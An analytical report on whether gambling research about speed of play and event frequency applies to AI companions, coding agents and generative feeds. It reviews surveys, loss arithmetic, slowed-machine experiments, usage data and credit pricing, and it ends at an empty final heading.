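# What gambling research on event frequency implies for rapid-feedback AI products

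## The gambling finding and the AI products it is applied to

Gambling games differ in how often they let a person bet. A lottery may hold two draws a week, while a slot machine that spins twelve times a minute lets a player get through a year's worth of those draws in under nine minutes. Gambling psychologists have long reported that problem gamblers are concentrated in the faster games. Several kinds of AI product also run in short loops, in which a person types or swipes, gets a response, and can then take another turn. The question is whether the findings about slot machines also apply to chatbots, coding assistants and streams of generated video.

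People who play fast, continuous games have gambling problems more often than people who play slow ones, but this association alone does not show that speed is the cause. Harris and Griffiths (2017) contrast the twice-weekly lottery with the five-second machine in *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling*. They call the relationship "largely correlational" and worry that the field treats it as better established than it is. They searched 25 years of publications and found only eleven studies of speed of play that met their criteria. Nine of these were experiments, which gave mixed results.

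### Speed as a feature of the product

Event frequency is the number of chances to bet, or to act and get an outcome, that a product offers in a given time. Researchers often state it as the number of seconds between bets. It is a structural characteristic, meaning a feature built into the product, like the size of the stake or the sound a machine makes, rather than a trait of the user. A machine that allows a bet every five seconds has a high event frequency even if someone plays it only once a year.

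The number of bets is also separate from event frequency. A lottery player can buy ten tickets for a single draw, which makes ten bets on one event. Griffiths and Auer (2013) point out in *The irrelevancy of game-type* that people can therefore overspend on a slow game too.

Continuous play is a format in which a gambler can place a new bet as soon as the outcome of the last one is known. Slot machines work this way, unlike weekly lotteries. Football betting was not continuous when a gambler placed one bet on the weekend's match and waited for the result. In-play betting made it continuous by taking bets during the match. A gambler can now place many bets during a single match, such as on the first goal, then on the number of yellow cards, then on the minute of a free kick.

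Griffiths and Auer go further, arguing that, leaving aside the individual gambler's vulnerability, the type of game is irrelevant and its pace is what matters. They imagine a slot machine that can be played only once a week, on which they say almost nobody could develop a problem, and compare it with keno, an existing lottery with a draw every few minutes. They acknowledge that scratchcards are a difficult case for this view. A buyer can scratch one card after another and learns each result immediately, yet a Dutch study of adult buyers found that the cards had little addictive potential. Griffiths and Auer suggest that this is because winners often have to take the card elsewhere to collect, so the money arrives minutes or days later. If that is right, a short gap between bets is not enough by itself to make a game addictive.

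### How researchers measure gambling problems

Gambling disorder is the clinical diagnosis for persistent gambling that causes impairment or distress. Diagnosis under the current American manual, the DSM-5, requires at least four of nine symptoms. The DSM-5, published in 2013, also moved the condition from the impulse-control disorders and grouped it with addictions to alcohol and other drugs, which Clark (2014), in *Disordered gambling*, describes as the formal recognition of behavioural addiction. A clinician must make the diagnosis, but most gambling studies rely on questionnaires, which produce a screening score for "problem gambling", a looser category.

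Gambling studies mostly use two questionnaires. The older is the South Oaks Gambling Screen (SOGS), which has 20 items based on the diagnostic criteria of the time. Lesieur and Blume (1987), in *The South Oaks Gambling Screen (SOGS)*, developed it with 1,616 people, of whom 867 were patients with diagnoses of substance abuse and pathological gambling and another 213 belonged to Gamblers Anonymous. Researchers commonly count a score of five or more as problem gambling, an all-or-nothing cut-off that reflects the screen's clinical origin.

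The Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), a Canadian questionnaire from 2001, has nine questions about the past year. Each has four answers, from "never" to "almost always", and the total score runs from 0 to 27. A score of 1 or 2 counts as low risk, 3 to 7 as moderate risk, and 8 or more as problem gambling. The *Gambling Survey for Great Britain*, which the Gambling Commission, the British regulator, runs every year, found that 2.4% of adults scored 8 or more in 2025, as did 4.0% of those who had gambled in the past year.

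Those percentages depend on how the survey reaches people. The Gambling Commission's survey typically produces higher scores than face-to-face surveys do. Based on its research, the Commission attributes much of the difference to people under-reporting to an interviewer. The index also mixes symptoms of addiction with bad consequences. The first of the nine items on the Commission's list, betting more than one can really afford to lose, is arguably a bit of both.

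The Gambling Commission's *Exploring the relationship between gambling activities and Problem Gambling Severity Index* (2025) compared past-year gamblers who had played a given game with those who had not. Online slots players had 14.7 times the odds of scoring 8 or more on the index compared with gamblers who had not played online slots. Much of that gap arose because slots players also tended to play other games. Adjusting for how many other games people played, how often they gambled, and their age, income and other circumstances reduced the figure to 3.2. Buyers of National Lottery draw tickets had about the same odds as other gamblers before these adjustments and lower odds after them.

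Sports betting offers a closer comparison, because the format can differ while the sport stays the same. In the Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain Year 2 topic report*, people who bet in-play every week were more than three times as likely to score 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index as those who did so less often. Ordinary weekly sports betting had no such link.

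Other results fit less well. The same analysis found no link for weekly play of online casino games, which are among the most continuous forms of gambling, perhaps because less frequent play is already associated with high scores. In the British figures, the activity with the largest share of problem gamblers is in-person betting on events such as elections and television contests, which is not a rapid format. Few people do it, and the Commission acknowledges that the reason for the result is unclear.

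Even where the pattern holds, fast gambling products differ from slow ones in more than speed. *Systematic Assessment of Gambling Type Involvement* attributes the strong association for gaming machines to a combination of high speed, continuity and conspicuous sensory stimuli. Traditional lotteries are slow, discontinuous and plain, so comparing them with gaming machines cannot separate the effect of speed from that of lights and music.

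### Heavy use and compulsive use

Most people who gamble often are not problem gamblers. *The association between gambling frequency and risk of harm* (Moore, Pryce and colleagues, 2026) analysed health surveys covering 16,648 people in England and Scotland who had gambled in the past year. Of the 2,222 who gambled at least twice a week, 1,849 (83%) scored zero on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), meaning they reported none of the problems it covers. Only 64, about 3%, scored 8 or more. Some respondents may have under-reported their problems, but under-reporting would have to be massive to reverse the finding.

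Frequent gambling is still a sign of risk. Those 64 people were more than half of everyone in the sample who scored that high, and only one of the 3,940 people who gambled once or twice a year did so. But frequent gambling isn't necessarily harmful. Someone who buys a ticket for each of two weekly draws falls into the most frequent group, and 44% of the sample played only lotteries. When Moore and colleagues left those people out, the link between frequency and the highest band of scores was no longer statistically significant, although the groups were by then very small.

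The same caution applies to hours spent with a chatbot or a feed. Compulsive use here means use that continues against the person's own intentions and despite harm. A woman who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening and is glad of it is a heavy user. If she has resolved several times to stop at midnight, keeps going until three, and is falling behind at work, her use is compulsive, even if she spends fewer hours on it in total. This is not a diagnosis, and psychiatrists disagree on how to define compulsivity. *Recent advances in understanding how compulsivity is related to behavioural addictions* (Solly, Albertella and colleagues, 2025) describes it broadly as repetitive behaviour out of line with a person's overall goals, which habit, the wish to relieve anxiety, or craving for a reward may drive. The paper also places gambling on a spectrum from recreational through hazardous to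 disordered, and notes that people can continue gambling at a hazardous level or improve without ever qualifying for a diagnosis.

### Three AI products and their loops

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker designed it for that. The user types or speaks a message, and a reply usually arrives within seconds. The user can send another message as soon as they have read the reply.

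A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and revises software. The user describes a feature or a bug in ordinary language and gets back changed code, often with a report of whether it passed its tests. A small fix may take less than a minute and a large job may take hours, but the user can start a second agent while waiting.

A generative feed is a scrolling stream of AI-made images or video. Each swipe shows a new clip, and the user can swipe again a second later. If the service also lets users make clips, they type a description and wait for the result, which is a slower loop inside the same app.

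Considering only timing, the feed is at least as fast as a slot machine, and the companion is somewhat slower because reading and typing take time. A long run by a coding agent is closer in duration to a football match.

### The argument from gambling to AI

The case for worrying about these products on the strength of gambling research is an argument from analogy, and it has three premises:

1. Fast loops help cause compulsive gambling.
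2. They do so through features that are not specific to money.
3. AI companions, coding agents and generative feeds have those features.

The conclusion is that these AI products carry a similar risk of compulsive use. Each premise needs its own test, because any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

Premise 1 already goes beyond the finding. The surveys establish that fast games and gambling problems are associated, but that could be because people with gambling problems seek out fast games. Showing that fast games cause gambling problems requires experiments that change only the pace of a game, along with studies that follow gamblers over time.

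Premise 2 has some support, because money is not the only reward in gambling. Griffiths and Auer mention excitement, self-esteem and the praise of friends. They also invoke the learning principle that rewards arriving after an unpredictable number of tries produce high rates of response, which does not obviously depend on money. But Clark asks how gambling can become addictive when, unlike addictive drugs, it does not act directly on the brain's reward system. One possible answer is that gambling addiction also requires mistaken thinking about chance, such as the belief that a win is due after a run of losses or that skill can influence a random result. If so, the analogy is doubtful for products that give users few or no odds to misread, such as AI companions. A programmer who feels that the next prompt is bound to fix the bug might be making a related mistake, but that would need evidence.

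Clark also describes a brain-imaging experiment in which 18 men with gambling disorder worked harder than healthy men for money and less hard for erotic pictures. This is some evidence that the disorder is specific to money, but it is limited because the men already had the disorder when they were scanned, and years of gambling may have made them more responsive to money. The experiment doesn't show how rapid feedback with another kind of reward would affect someone who starts out healthy.

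Premise 3 may well be true of one product and false of another. A product's pace is easy to check, but it is harder to establish whether its rewards are unpredictable in the relevant way, whether its feedback misleads people about how they are doing, and whether it lacks natural stopping points.

The harms of AI companions may also be less similar to those of gambling than the conclusion suggests. Among past-year gamblers in the 2025 British survey, the most common bad consequences were cutting back on everyday spending (6.4%), lying to family (5.9%) and using savings or borrowing (5.8%). Two of those three are about money, and a companion with a flat monthly fee cannot easily use up anyone's savings. The loss of control could carry over, along with the harm it does to sleep, work and relationships. Even if one of the argument's premises is false, the products could still be harmful. For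 example, people might come to use a companion compulsively out of loneliness, with event frequency playing hardly any part. Only evidence about the people who use it could establish whether that happens.

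## How fast loops multiply bets, costs and rewards

To play a slot machine, a player stakes money, say £1, and presses a button. The reels spin for a couple of seconds, then stop and show whether the player has won. There may be a short pause before the machine accepts another stake. Other gambling games have the same cycle of stake, wait, outcome and pause, though in a weekly lottery it takes days.

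The bet-to-outcome interval is the time between placing a bet and learning the result, while event frequency depends on the length of the whole cycle from one bet to the next. Harris and Griffiths illustrate the difference with a hypothetical machine that spins its reels for two seconds, then locks for one. The player learns each result after two seconds but can bet only once every three, so the lock reduces the maximum from 1,800 bets an hour to 1,200.

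Lengthening the lockout to three seconds would cut the maximum to 720 bets an hour but leave each result as immediate as before. Making the reels spin for four seconds, with the original lockout, would set the same maximum but delay each result. The two changes should work equally well if harm comes from the number of bets, but only the longer spin should help if it comes from the immediacy of the result.

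Winners also face a delay before they can spend their money, which Parke, Parke and Blaszczynski (2016) call the payout interval in *Key Issues in Product-Based Harm Minimisation*. An online casino may take three or four days to send winnings to a customer's account. Scratchcard winners can face a similar delay, but online gamblers can immediately bet their winnings again on the same site.

A machine's design limits how fast people can bet, and players differ in how close they come to that limit. In a British arcade experiment that Harris and Griffiths review, regular gamblers made about eight bets a minute on slot machines and occasional gamblers made about six. In interviews, two recovering problem gamblers said they preferred electronic roulette to the table game because they didn't have to wait for staff to count and rake in the chips. Some gamblers used an autoplay function, and a few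 played several machines at once.

### What an hour of play costs

The average cost of an hour's gambling is the product of three numbers:

Expected loss per hour = stake × house edge × bets per hour

The house edge is the share of each stake that the operator keeps on average, so a slot machine that pays back 96% of stakes has an edge of 4%. British rules allow online slots to run no faster than one spin every 2.5 seconds, or 1,440 spins an hour. At that pace, a player staking £1 a spin against a 4% edge loses an average of £57.60 an hour. At a roulette table with one spin a minute and an edge of 2.7%, a player staking £1 a spin loses an average of £1.62 an hour. The hourly loss on the slot is about 36 times as large because the slot takes 24 times as many bets and its edge is about 1.5 times as high.

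Players can stake £1,440 in that hour without starting with that much, because they bet their winnings again. Someone who starts with £20 and plays until it is gone will last an average of 500 spins on this slot machine, or about 21 minutes, compared with a little over 12 hours at the roulette table. Faster play therefore shortens the session for a gambler who sticks to a budget, but doesn't increase the loss. The hourly figure is a better guide for someone who plays for a fixed time or keeps adding money.

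The Gambling Commission uses the same three quantities to describe the intensity of machine play. Parke and colleagues publish its calculations for the machines that were legal in Britain in 2016. A £1 slot machine of the kind found in pubs, with a spin every 2.5 seconds and a payback of 75%, had an expected loss of £360 an hour. Roulette on a betting-shop machine at £50 a spin had a lower expected loss, £243 an hour, because it allowed a spin only every 20 seconds and paid back 97.3%. Parke and colleagues used these figures to argue against cutting the maximum stake on betting-shop machines to £2 without also considering speed and payback. The government later cut the maximum stake to £2.

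Records of actual play partly support their point. The average stake was £14.08 on the betting-shop roulette machines and £0.83 on a category of faster slot machines, yet the average net loss was almost the same, at £6.31 and £6.37. The stake alone is therefore a poor guide to losses, although these figures don't show that speed exactly made up for the smaller stakes, because players choose how long to stay.

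The Commission's figures are based on play at top speed, so they overstate the cost of a typical hour. According to the British government's *Evaluation of Gaming Machine* regulations, real roulette play on these machines averaged about 37 seconds a spin. At that pace, the expected loss at £50 a spin falls from £243 to about £130 an hour. Online slots sessions in Britain also averaged only 16 minutes in the last quarter of 2025, and about 4.4% ran for more than an hour, according to Amusement Network's *UK Gambling Commission Releases Latest Operator Behaviour Data to December 2025* (2026). Sixteen minutes at the £1 slot machine in the first example would cost £15.36 on average.

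### Why more bets make a loss more certain

Faster play also makes a player less likely to finish ahead. A £1 bet on red at a roulette wheel with 37 pockets, 18 of them red, wins £1 with a probability of 18/37 and loses £1 with a probability of 19/37, so the average loss is 2.7p. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is almost exactly £1, so luck affects the result of a single spin far more than the house edge does.

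The expected loss over N spins is N times the expected loss on one spin, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of N, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. After 100 spins the expected loss is £2.70 and the standard deviation is £10, so many players are still ahead. After 10,000 spins the expected loss is £270 and the standard deviation is £100, so hardly any players are ahead.

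Suppose one wheel spins once a minute and another, with identical odds, spins every 2.5 seconds. After an hour, a player has a 37% chance of being ahead at the slow wheel and a 15% chance at the fast one. After ten hours, those chances fall to 24% and less than 0.1%. The expected loss equals the standard deviation after about 1,370 spins, which takes nearly 23 hours at the slow wheel and 57 minutes at the fast one.

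Slot machines take more spins to reach this point because they pay a few large prizes and many small ones. The gambling industry calls this spread of results volatility. Parke and colleagues illustrate it with two extreme games. One pays back 99% of stakes in a single jackpot, so everyone except the winner loses everything. The other returns half the stake on every spin. Nearly all players do worse in the first game, even though its house edge is far lower.

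Because of volatility, a player can also lose far more in one session than the formula predicts. In another of their examples, a player with £30 bets £2 a spin on a machine that pays back 90% on average, and has nothing left after 17 spins, which take under a minute at about three seconds each. The expected loss on those spins is only £3.40.

### The same cycle in AI products

An AI product has a similar cycle, with a swipe, a message or a task in place of the bet. The paces below for AI products are illustrative round numbers. The two gambling examples are included for comparison.

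| Loop | Events an hour | What the user stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Slot machine, one spin every 2.5 seconds | 1,440 | Money, time |
| Generative feed, one clip every 10 seconds | 360 | Time, attention |
| AI companion, one exchange every 30 seconds | 120 | Time, attention, personal disclosure |
| Table roulette, one spin a minute | 60 | Money, time |
| Coding agent, one task every 5 minutes | 12 | Credits or part of an allowance, time, attention |
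| Six coding agents in parallel, 5 minutes a task | 72 | The same, with credits going six times as fast |

The five-minute task is longer than most, according to usage data from coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to have their work logged. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent typically worked for about 20 seconds before handing back to the user, and nine times out of ten for less than a minute and a half. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a median of about 45 seconds. In *SWE-chat*, requests to write or restructure code took much longer, 6.3 minutes on average, presumably because a few very long runs pull up the mean.

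A 20-second turn produces fewer than 180 events an hour because the 20 seconds corresponds only to the interval between bet and outcome. The user then has to read the result and write the next request, and the product does not control how long that takes. A two-second spin produced fewer than 1,800 bets an hour for the same reason.

Running several agents at once makes results arrive more often. If six agents each take five minutes, a result arrives every 50 seconds on average. That rate, 72 an hour, is a maximum, since somebody has to read the results. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), developers estimated that they did about 45% of their coding in several AI sessions at once, and they typically opened another session to fill the wait for the first. One said that it became "like you're doing full-time coding again". Gamblers who play several machines at once also fill the wait, though a developer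 may be doing it to finish work sooner.

The count also depends on what qualifies as an event. In the software project that *Codified Context* (2026) describes, 2,801 human prompts set off 16,522 turns in which agents worked without a new instruction. Counting those turns instead of the prompts would make the loop look about six times as fast. Agent turns matter more for the bill, but human prompts are the better measure for compulsive use because they are the points at which a person acts and then finds out what happened.

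Speed also affects money and time differently. Money and credits follow the gambling formula, so twice as many events at the same price cost twice as much. An hour of watching takes an hour whether the clips last ten seconds or ten minutes, so speed can increase the time spent only if it makes people stay longer. Coding agents already take up a lot of time. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, although that figure alone doesn't show whether they wish they spent less.

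Disclosure is the least like a bet. A person who sends an AI companion 120 messages in an hour has 120 chances to reveal something private, and no later message can take it back. But most of those messages may reveal nothing new, so the loss of privacy depends much more on what the person says than on how fast they say it.

### Whether the user gains or loses

In each case speed multiplies whatever one event is worth on average:

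Net value per hour = average value of one event × events per hour

Gambling is designed so that bets lose the player money on average, since the house edge is how the operator makes money. A player may still think an evening's entertainment was worth the price. But betting faster can't make the average return positive, and it makes the losses add up sooner.

Gambling loses money on average, but an AI product can either save or lose time. Suppose that checking an agent's work takes four minutes and a successful task saves ten. If 60% of tasks succeed, each task saves a net two minutes on average, so 12 tasks an hour save 24 minutes. If only 30% succeed, each task loses a minute on average, and the same pace loses 12 minutes an hour. The square-root rule applies here too. When the average is positive, doing more tasks makes a net gain more certain, just as more spins make a gambler's loss more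 certain.

For coding agents, there is some evidence that the average is often positive. Baumann and colleagues found that 87.5% of sessions scored 50 or more out of 100 for success. A language model scored the sessions, and its ratings were similar to those two human annotators gave a sample of 100 sessions. The data may be missing sessions that developers abandoned. If these made up 30% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average score would drop from 73 to 51.

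In the same data, however, developers saved only 59% of the agents' code to their projects, and users interrupted or objected to the agent on half of their prompts. Discarded code differs from a lost stake because a failed attempt can show the developer what to try next. Still, many individual events evidently disappoint users even when the session as a whole succeeds.

The value of an event also depends on how people use the tool. When agents wrote more than 99% of the saved code, the median cost was $2.71 per 100 lines, compared with $0.92 when developer and agent shared the writing. The code written almost entirely by agents also had about three times as many security weaknesses per line. The developers chose how to work and may have been doing different kinds of task, so sharing the work may not have caused the better results.

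Speed can change the value of each event in an AI product, whereas a slot machine's edge stays the same however fast anyone plays. In the example above, a person who needs four minutes to check each task can check at most 15 an hour, but six agents would deliver 72. The user can leave some agents idle or check less carefully, and careless checking could turn a gain into a loss. With a feed, the more likely problem is that the three-hundredth clip is worth less to the viewer than the third.

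A high event frequency alone doesn't determine whether an AI product leaves its users worse off. People may also use a product compulsively even when the average event benefits them. For example, an agent might save a programmer several hours over a week but keep them up later than they intended. Any estimate of an event's value has to include the lost sleep, and the last events of a late night may be worth much less than the first.

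### Subscriptions and credits

Pricing determines whether speed can multiply a financial loss. With a flat monthly fee and no limit on use, extra messages add nothing to the bill, and a faster product lowers the average cost per event. This limits the user's spending but also removes one reason to stop. With metered credits, each event has its own price, like a spin on a slot machine, so faster use can increase spending.

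Coding agents have been moving towards usage-based pricing. GitHub (2026), the code-hosting company, switched its Copilot assistant to credits on 1 June, explaining that a quick question and an agent session of several hours could previously cost the user the same amount. Under GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*, one credit is worth one US cent, and the $10 monthly plan includes 1,500 credits. The cost of a request depends on the model and the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that the model reads and writes. Automatic code completions remain unlimited on paid plans.

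If a typical agent task used 50 credits, again an illustrative figure, the $10 plan would cover 30 tasks. These would last two and a half hours at 12 tasks an hour, or 25 minutes with six agents working in parallel. Further use with six agents would cost $36 an hour. This is comparable to the £57.60 a slot-machine player loses after prizes, though the $36 pays for work.

A slot player also knows the stake before pressing the button. Someone using an AI agent often learns the price only afterwards, because nobody knows in advance how many tokens a task will take, though GitHub does let users set a spending limit for a session. TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026) quotes a Copilot subscriber who said that two requests had used up a month's allowance and almost $8 more, and a subscriber to Cursor, another coding tool, who said that one small task had used about 21% of a monthly quota. TokenPlans,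 a price-comparison site, picked these complaints from online forums, so they don't show how common such cases are.

Some subscriptions fall between the two models. A fixed fee buys a limited amount of use, so the price of each event can rise while the monthly bill stays the same. In November 2026, subscribers to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, began to reach their limits sooner for the same fee. Gupta (2026) reports in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* that OpenAI explained it had been undercounting the usage from some requests, but that its email to users gave no figures.

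Running out of credits could act as a stopping cue, since it interrupts the work and shows the user how much they have spent. Its effect depends largely on what the product offers at that moment. As Copilot users approach their limit, GitHub prompts them to upgrade to a more expensive plan. Once they run out, they can also set a budget for extra usage or wait for the next month's allowance. Unused credits expire at the end of the month, so people with credits left have a reason to use the tool more.

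## What happens when a gambling game is slowed down or speeded up

A faster slot machine takes more bets an hour if people play it the same way as a slow one, but they may play differently. Someone who finds a slow machine dull might leave early, or raise the stake to make up for the missing spins. Researchers test this by giving gamblers versions of a game with different intervals between bets and recording what they do.

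Eight of the nine experiments that Harris and Griffiths reviewed varied the speed of a game in this way; the ninth only measured how fast people chose to play. Gamblers fairly consistently liked the faster versions more, but the effects on their behaviour differed between experiments. Few experiments have followed. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a 2024 review of 55 studies, found only one that varied speed.

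### Excitement and preference

In an Australian laboratory, Delfabbro and colleagues gave 24 gamblers three minutes on each of four simulated slot machines, two with 3.5 seconds between bets and two with five seconds. The gamblers rated the faster machines as more exciting and preferred them. Speed seemed to affect ratings similarly for the ten who had a gambling problem and the 14 who didn't, but with so few people, the study could have detected only a very large difference between the groups.

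The pattern was stronger in a later British experiment. In *The Relationship Between Gambling Event Frequency, Motor Response Inhibition, Arousal, and Dissociative Experience* (Harris, Gous and colleagues, 2020), 50 regular gamblers without gambling problems played a simulated slot machine for real money. They rated how aroused they felt on a nine-point scale, and the average was 6.7 when bets were 1.5 seconds apart, 5.6 at three seconds and 3.6 at 4.5 seconds. Their ratings of how pleasant the game was also fell as it slowed, from 5.7 to 3.4.

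In real venues the effect was smaller. Blaszczynski and colleagues modified gaming machines in hotels and clubs around Sydney, and players were less satisfied with the ones slowed to five seconds. But the largest difference in any rating was under 9%. 53% of players wanted to continue on the modified machines, compared with 54% on the ordinary ones. Speed was the only modification that players could identify, and just 14% did so.

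Mentzoni and colleagues assigned 62 Norwegian students to a simulated slot machine that showed the result 0.4, 1.7 or 3 seconds after the bet, and found no effect of the delay on enjoyment. Even the slowest version is about as fast as an ordinary machine, so perhaps none of the students waited long enough to get bored.

Worhunsky and Rogers (2018), in *An initial investigation of individual rate-of-play preferences*, tried to measure each gambler's preferred speed. They offered 72 men who gambled regularly a series of paired slot machines that differed only in speed, and let them play whichever they wanted. Each man's choices determined the speeds of the next pair, so that the speeds gradually approached his preference. The estimates ranged from 0.3 to 7.3 seconds a game, and men with gambling problems did not prefer faster games than men without.

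The estimates are rough, though, because for 38 of the 72 men the procedure ran out of rounds before it settled on a speed, and those 38 had more gambling problems on average than the rest. Still, the result counts against the idea that problem gamblers as a group want a faster machine than other people do. The main experimental evidence for that idea comes from a much smaller group of gamblers in Denmark.

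### Playing until told to stop

Linnet and colleagues recruited 15 "pathological gamblers", the older term for people with gambling disorder, most of whom were in treatment, and 15 people without gambling problems. Each played a popular Danish slot machine on two settings, one with two seconds between games and one with three. They could play for as long as they liked, up to an hour, but were not told about the limit in advance. The credits were free, so nobody could lose their own money.

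On the two-second machine, nine of the 15 pathological gamblers (60%) were still playing when the hour ended, compared with one of the 15 others (6.7%). On the three-second machine, the figures were six (40%) and three (20%). Only the difference on the two-second machine was statistically significant. The pathological gamblers also reported more excitement and a stronger desire to play again than the others, but these differences too were significant only on the two-second machine.

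To show that one extra second made the pathological gamblers behave more like everyone else, a test has to compare the gap between the two groups at one speed with the gap at the other. Finding a significant gap at one speed and a non-significant gap at the other is not enough, because one result may fall just inside the threshold for significance and the other just outside it.

The numbers of people involved are small. The gap between the groups shrank from eight people to three, partly because two more *non*-problem gamblers played to the end on the slower machine, which is an undesirable effect for a safety measure. The number of pathological gamblers who played to the end fell by three. Suppose that exactly three of them stopped earlier on the slow machine and none did the opposite. If speed made no difference, all three changes would go in the same direction one time in four. Any other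 pattern that fits the totals would be weaker evidence.

Experiments with small groups also miss real effects. With 15 people in each of two groups, an experiment has the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about one standard deviation, which is large for psychology. If the true difference were half a standard deviation, the chance would be only about a quarter, and researchers would need 64 people in each group to raise it to 80%. So the non-significant results at three seconds are weak evidence that the groups had become alike. Harris and Griffiths point out that the pathological gamblers still rated their excitement and desire to continue roughly 40–60% higher than the other group did.

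Small experiments that find a significant difference tend to exaggerate its size. Two groups of 15 have to differ by about three-quarters of a standard deviation to reach significance. If the real difference is half a standard deviation, every significant result will overstate it by at least 50%.

The two Danish machines differed in payback as well as speed. The fast one paid back 83% on average and the slow one only 50%, although an hour's play was too short for that difference to show up reliably. On the slow machine, people who won less often tended to stop sooner, so some of them may have left because it paid out too little.

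In a Canadian experiment, Loba and colleagues studied 60 regular players of video lottery terminals, which are much like slot machines. The 29 players who were pathological gamblers reported more difficulty stopping than the others did when the game ran faster with the sound on. The experimenters changed speed and sound together, so the result may be due to either one or to the combination. They also did not report how many seconds apart the games were.

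### Slower machines in clubs and hotels

The largest experiment on slot machines found that speed had little effect. In *Structural Changes to Electronic Gaming Machines as Effective Harm Minimization Strategies*, Sharpe, Walker, Coughlan and colleagues (2005) observed 779 people gambling in clubs and hotels in New South Wales. Their eight machines differed in the interval between bets (3.5 or 5 seconds), the maximum bet, and the largest banknote they accepted.

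Slowing the machines to five seconds had no significant effect on how long people played, how many bets they made, how much they lost, or how much they drank and smoked while playing. Capping the bet at $1 reduced all of these.

Surprisingly, slowing the game had no effect on the number of bets. Raising the minimum time per bet from 3.5 to 5 seconds cuts the maximum from about 1,030 bets an hour to 720, so people who played at full speed for the same time would have made 30% fewer. But a speed limit affects only people who would otherwise bet faster, and many may already have been betting more slowly, since gamblers also stop to watch, drink, talk or change the stake.

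Account data from online casinos make this plausible. In *The relationship between structural characteristics and gambling behaviour* (2023), Auer and Griffiths analysed more than 760,000 sessions by customers of a European operator and found an average gap of 6.1 seconds between slot bets. If players in New South Wales were similar, a five-second minimum would have left much of their play unchanged.

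The $1 result makes it harder to dismiss the study as too insensitive to detect anything, because the same measures in the same venues showed an effect of stake but not of speed. But the study does not show that speed is harmless to people with gambling problems. About a fifth of those who completed the South Oaks Gambling Screen scored five or more, too few to test whether slower machines helped them in particular. People may also have gambled more carefully because they knew researchers were watching.

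Three of the five researchers had earlier written *The Assessment of the Impact of the Reconfiguration on Electronic Gaming Machines* (2001) for the Gaming Industry Operators Group. Machine operators might welcome a finding that speed hardly matters, but they would not welcome one in favour of a $1 maximum bet.

### More bets, but not clearly more time

Several experiments found that people play more games when the games are faster. This doesn't by itself show that speed makes people want to gamble more, because anyone who plays for a fixed time will get through more games if each one is faster.

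Chóliz, for example, had ten problem gamblers in treatment play a simulated slot machine that delivered the result after either two or ten seconds. They played 56 games with the short delay and 39 with the long one. If their playing time was limited, that could explain the difference. They may also have spent longer playing with the long delay, since 39 games at ten seconds each take 390 seconds, while 56 games at two seconds each take 112.

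Ladouceur and Sévigny compared five-second games with 15-second games in an experiment with 43 people in Quebec. The faster group played more games, but did not spend significantly more time or money, or report more desire to continue. The study provides little evidence about heavy gamblers, because its participants gambled about once every two months and none had a gambling problem. Participants also found the games dull, rating their motivation to continue at about 2.5 out of 10 at either speed. The "fast" setting was slower than the "slow" setting in the Danish experiment, which is one reason results are hard to compare across studies.

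In the second stage of their experiment, Worhunsky and Rogers had each man play three machines: one at his estimated preferred speed, one about 0.8 seconds faster on average, and one about 0.9 seconds slower. The men had to play each machine for two minutes and could then continue for up to two more. In the optional period they spent the most on the fastest machine because they played more games on it. They did not stay on it longer or place larger bets.

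They also had a good reason to. The experimenters had set all three machines to pay back about 130% of stakes and had told the men that they would receive their winnings, so playing faster earned more money an hour. The extra spending therefore isn't evidence of lost control.

The largest experiment on speed used online roulette (Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, 2022, *A speed-of-play limit reduces gambling expenditure in an online roulette game*). The researchers gave 1,002 experienced players in the UK £4 each to bet or keep. Bets could not exceed £2. One group played the normal game, and the other could spin only once every 60 seconds. According to CQUniversity, where Newall worked, the time between spins averaged 21 seconds in the normal game and 89 seconds in the slow one.

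*Innovation, transition, change* (Wheaton, Collard and Nairn, 2024), a review of measures against gambling harm, reports that slowing a gambling game reduced betting slightly. Players bet an average of 41.7% of their available money in the normal game and 37.1% in the slow one, and made 1.6 fewer spins in the slow game. Slowing the game did not reduce the number of people who gambled at all or the number who lost everything.

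This effect is much smaller than it would have been if everyone had played for the same fixed time. Each spin took more than four times as long in the slow game, so people in that group would have made about 76% fewer spins. The share of money bet fell by only about 11%, because they gambled for longer. The sums were also very small. Betting 5% less of a £4 fund saves less than a penny on average at roulette's usual house edge of 2.7%. Someone gambling with their own wages might respond differently.

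The experiments that measured time give little sign that faster games keep people playing for longer:

| Experiment | Seconds between bets | Betting | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linnet and colleagues | 2 or 3 | – | 9 of 15 pathological gamblers played the full hour at 2 seconds, 6 of 15 at 3 |
| Sharpe and colleagues | 3.5 or 5 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Ladouceur and Sévigny | 5 or 15 | More games at 5 seconds, but no clear difference in money | No clear difference |
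| Worhunsky and Rogers | Just under a second either side of each man's preference | More spending on the fastest machine | No clear difference |
| Newall and colleagues | 21 or 89 | Less in the slow game | Longer in the slow game |

People who use an AI companion or a feed on a flat fee mainly spend time, not money, so these experiments do little to support the analogy, though they do not refute it either. The roulette players had a small fund that lasts longer in a slow game, whereas a feed never runs out of clips.

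Using account data, Auer and Griffiths concluded that event frequency was the most important feature of a game in determining how many bets people placed. This is partly arithmetic, because a faster game allows more bets in the same time. But all the structural characteristics in their analysis together explained only 7.7% of the variation in the number of bets per session. In an earlier study of Norwegian terminals, the figure was 42%.

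Pace also depends partly on the player. *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* describes an experiment by Ferrari and colleagues with 60 students who had never played slot machines. Each student played 200 spins on three visits, about a week apart. They played faster as each session went on, and faster again on later visits. So if experienced gamblers bet quickly, some of that speed may be a result of their gambling rather than a cause of it.

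### Self-control and keeping track

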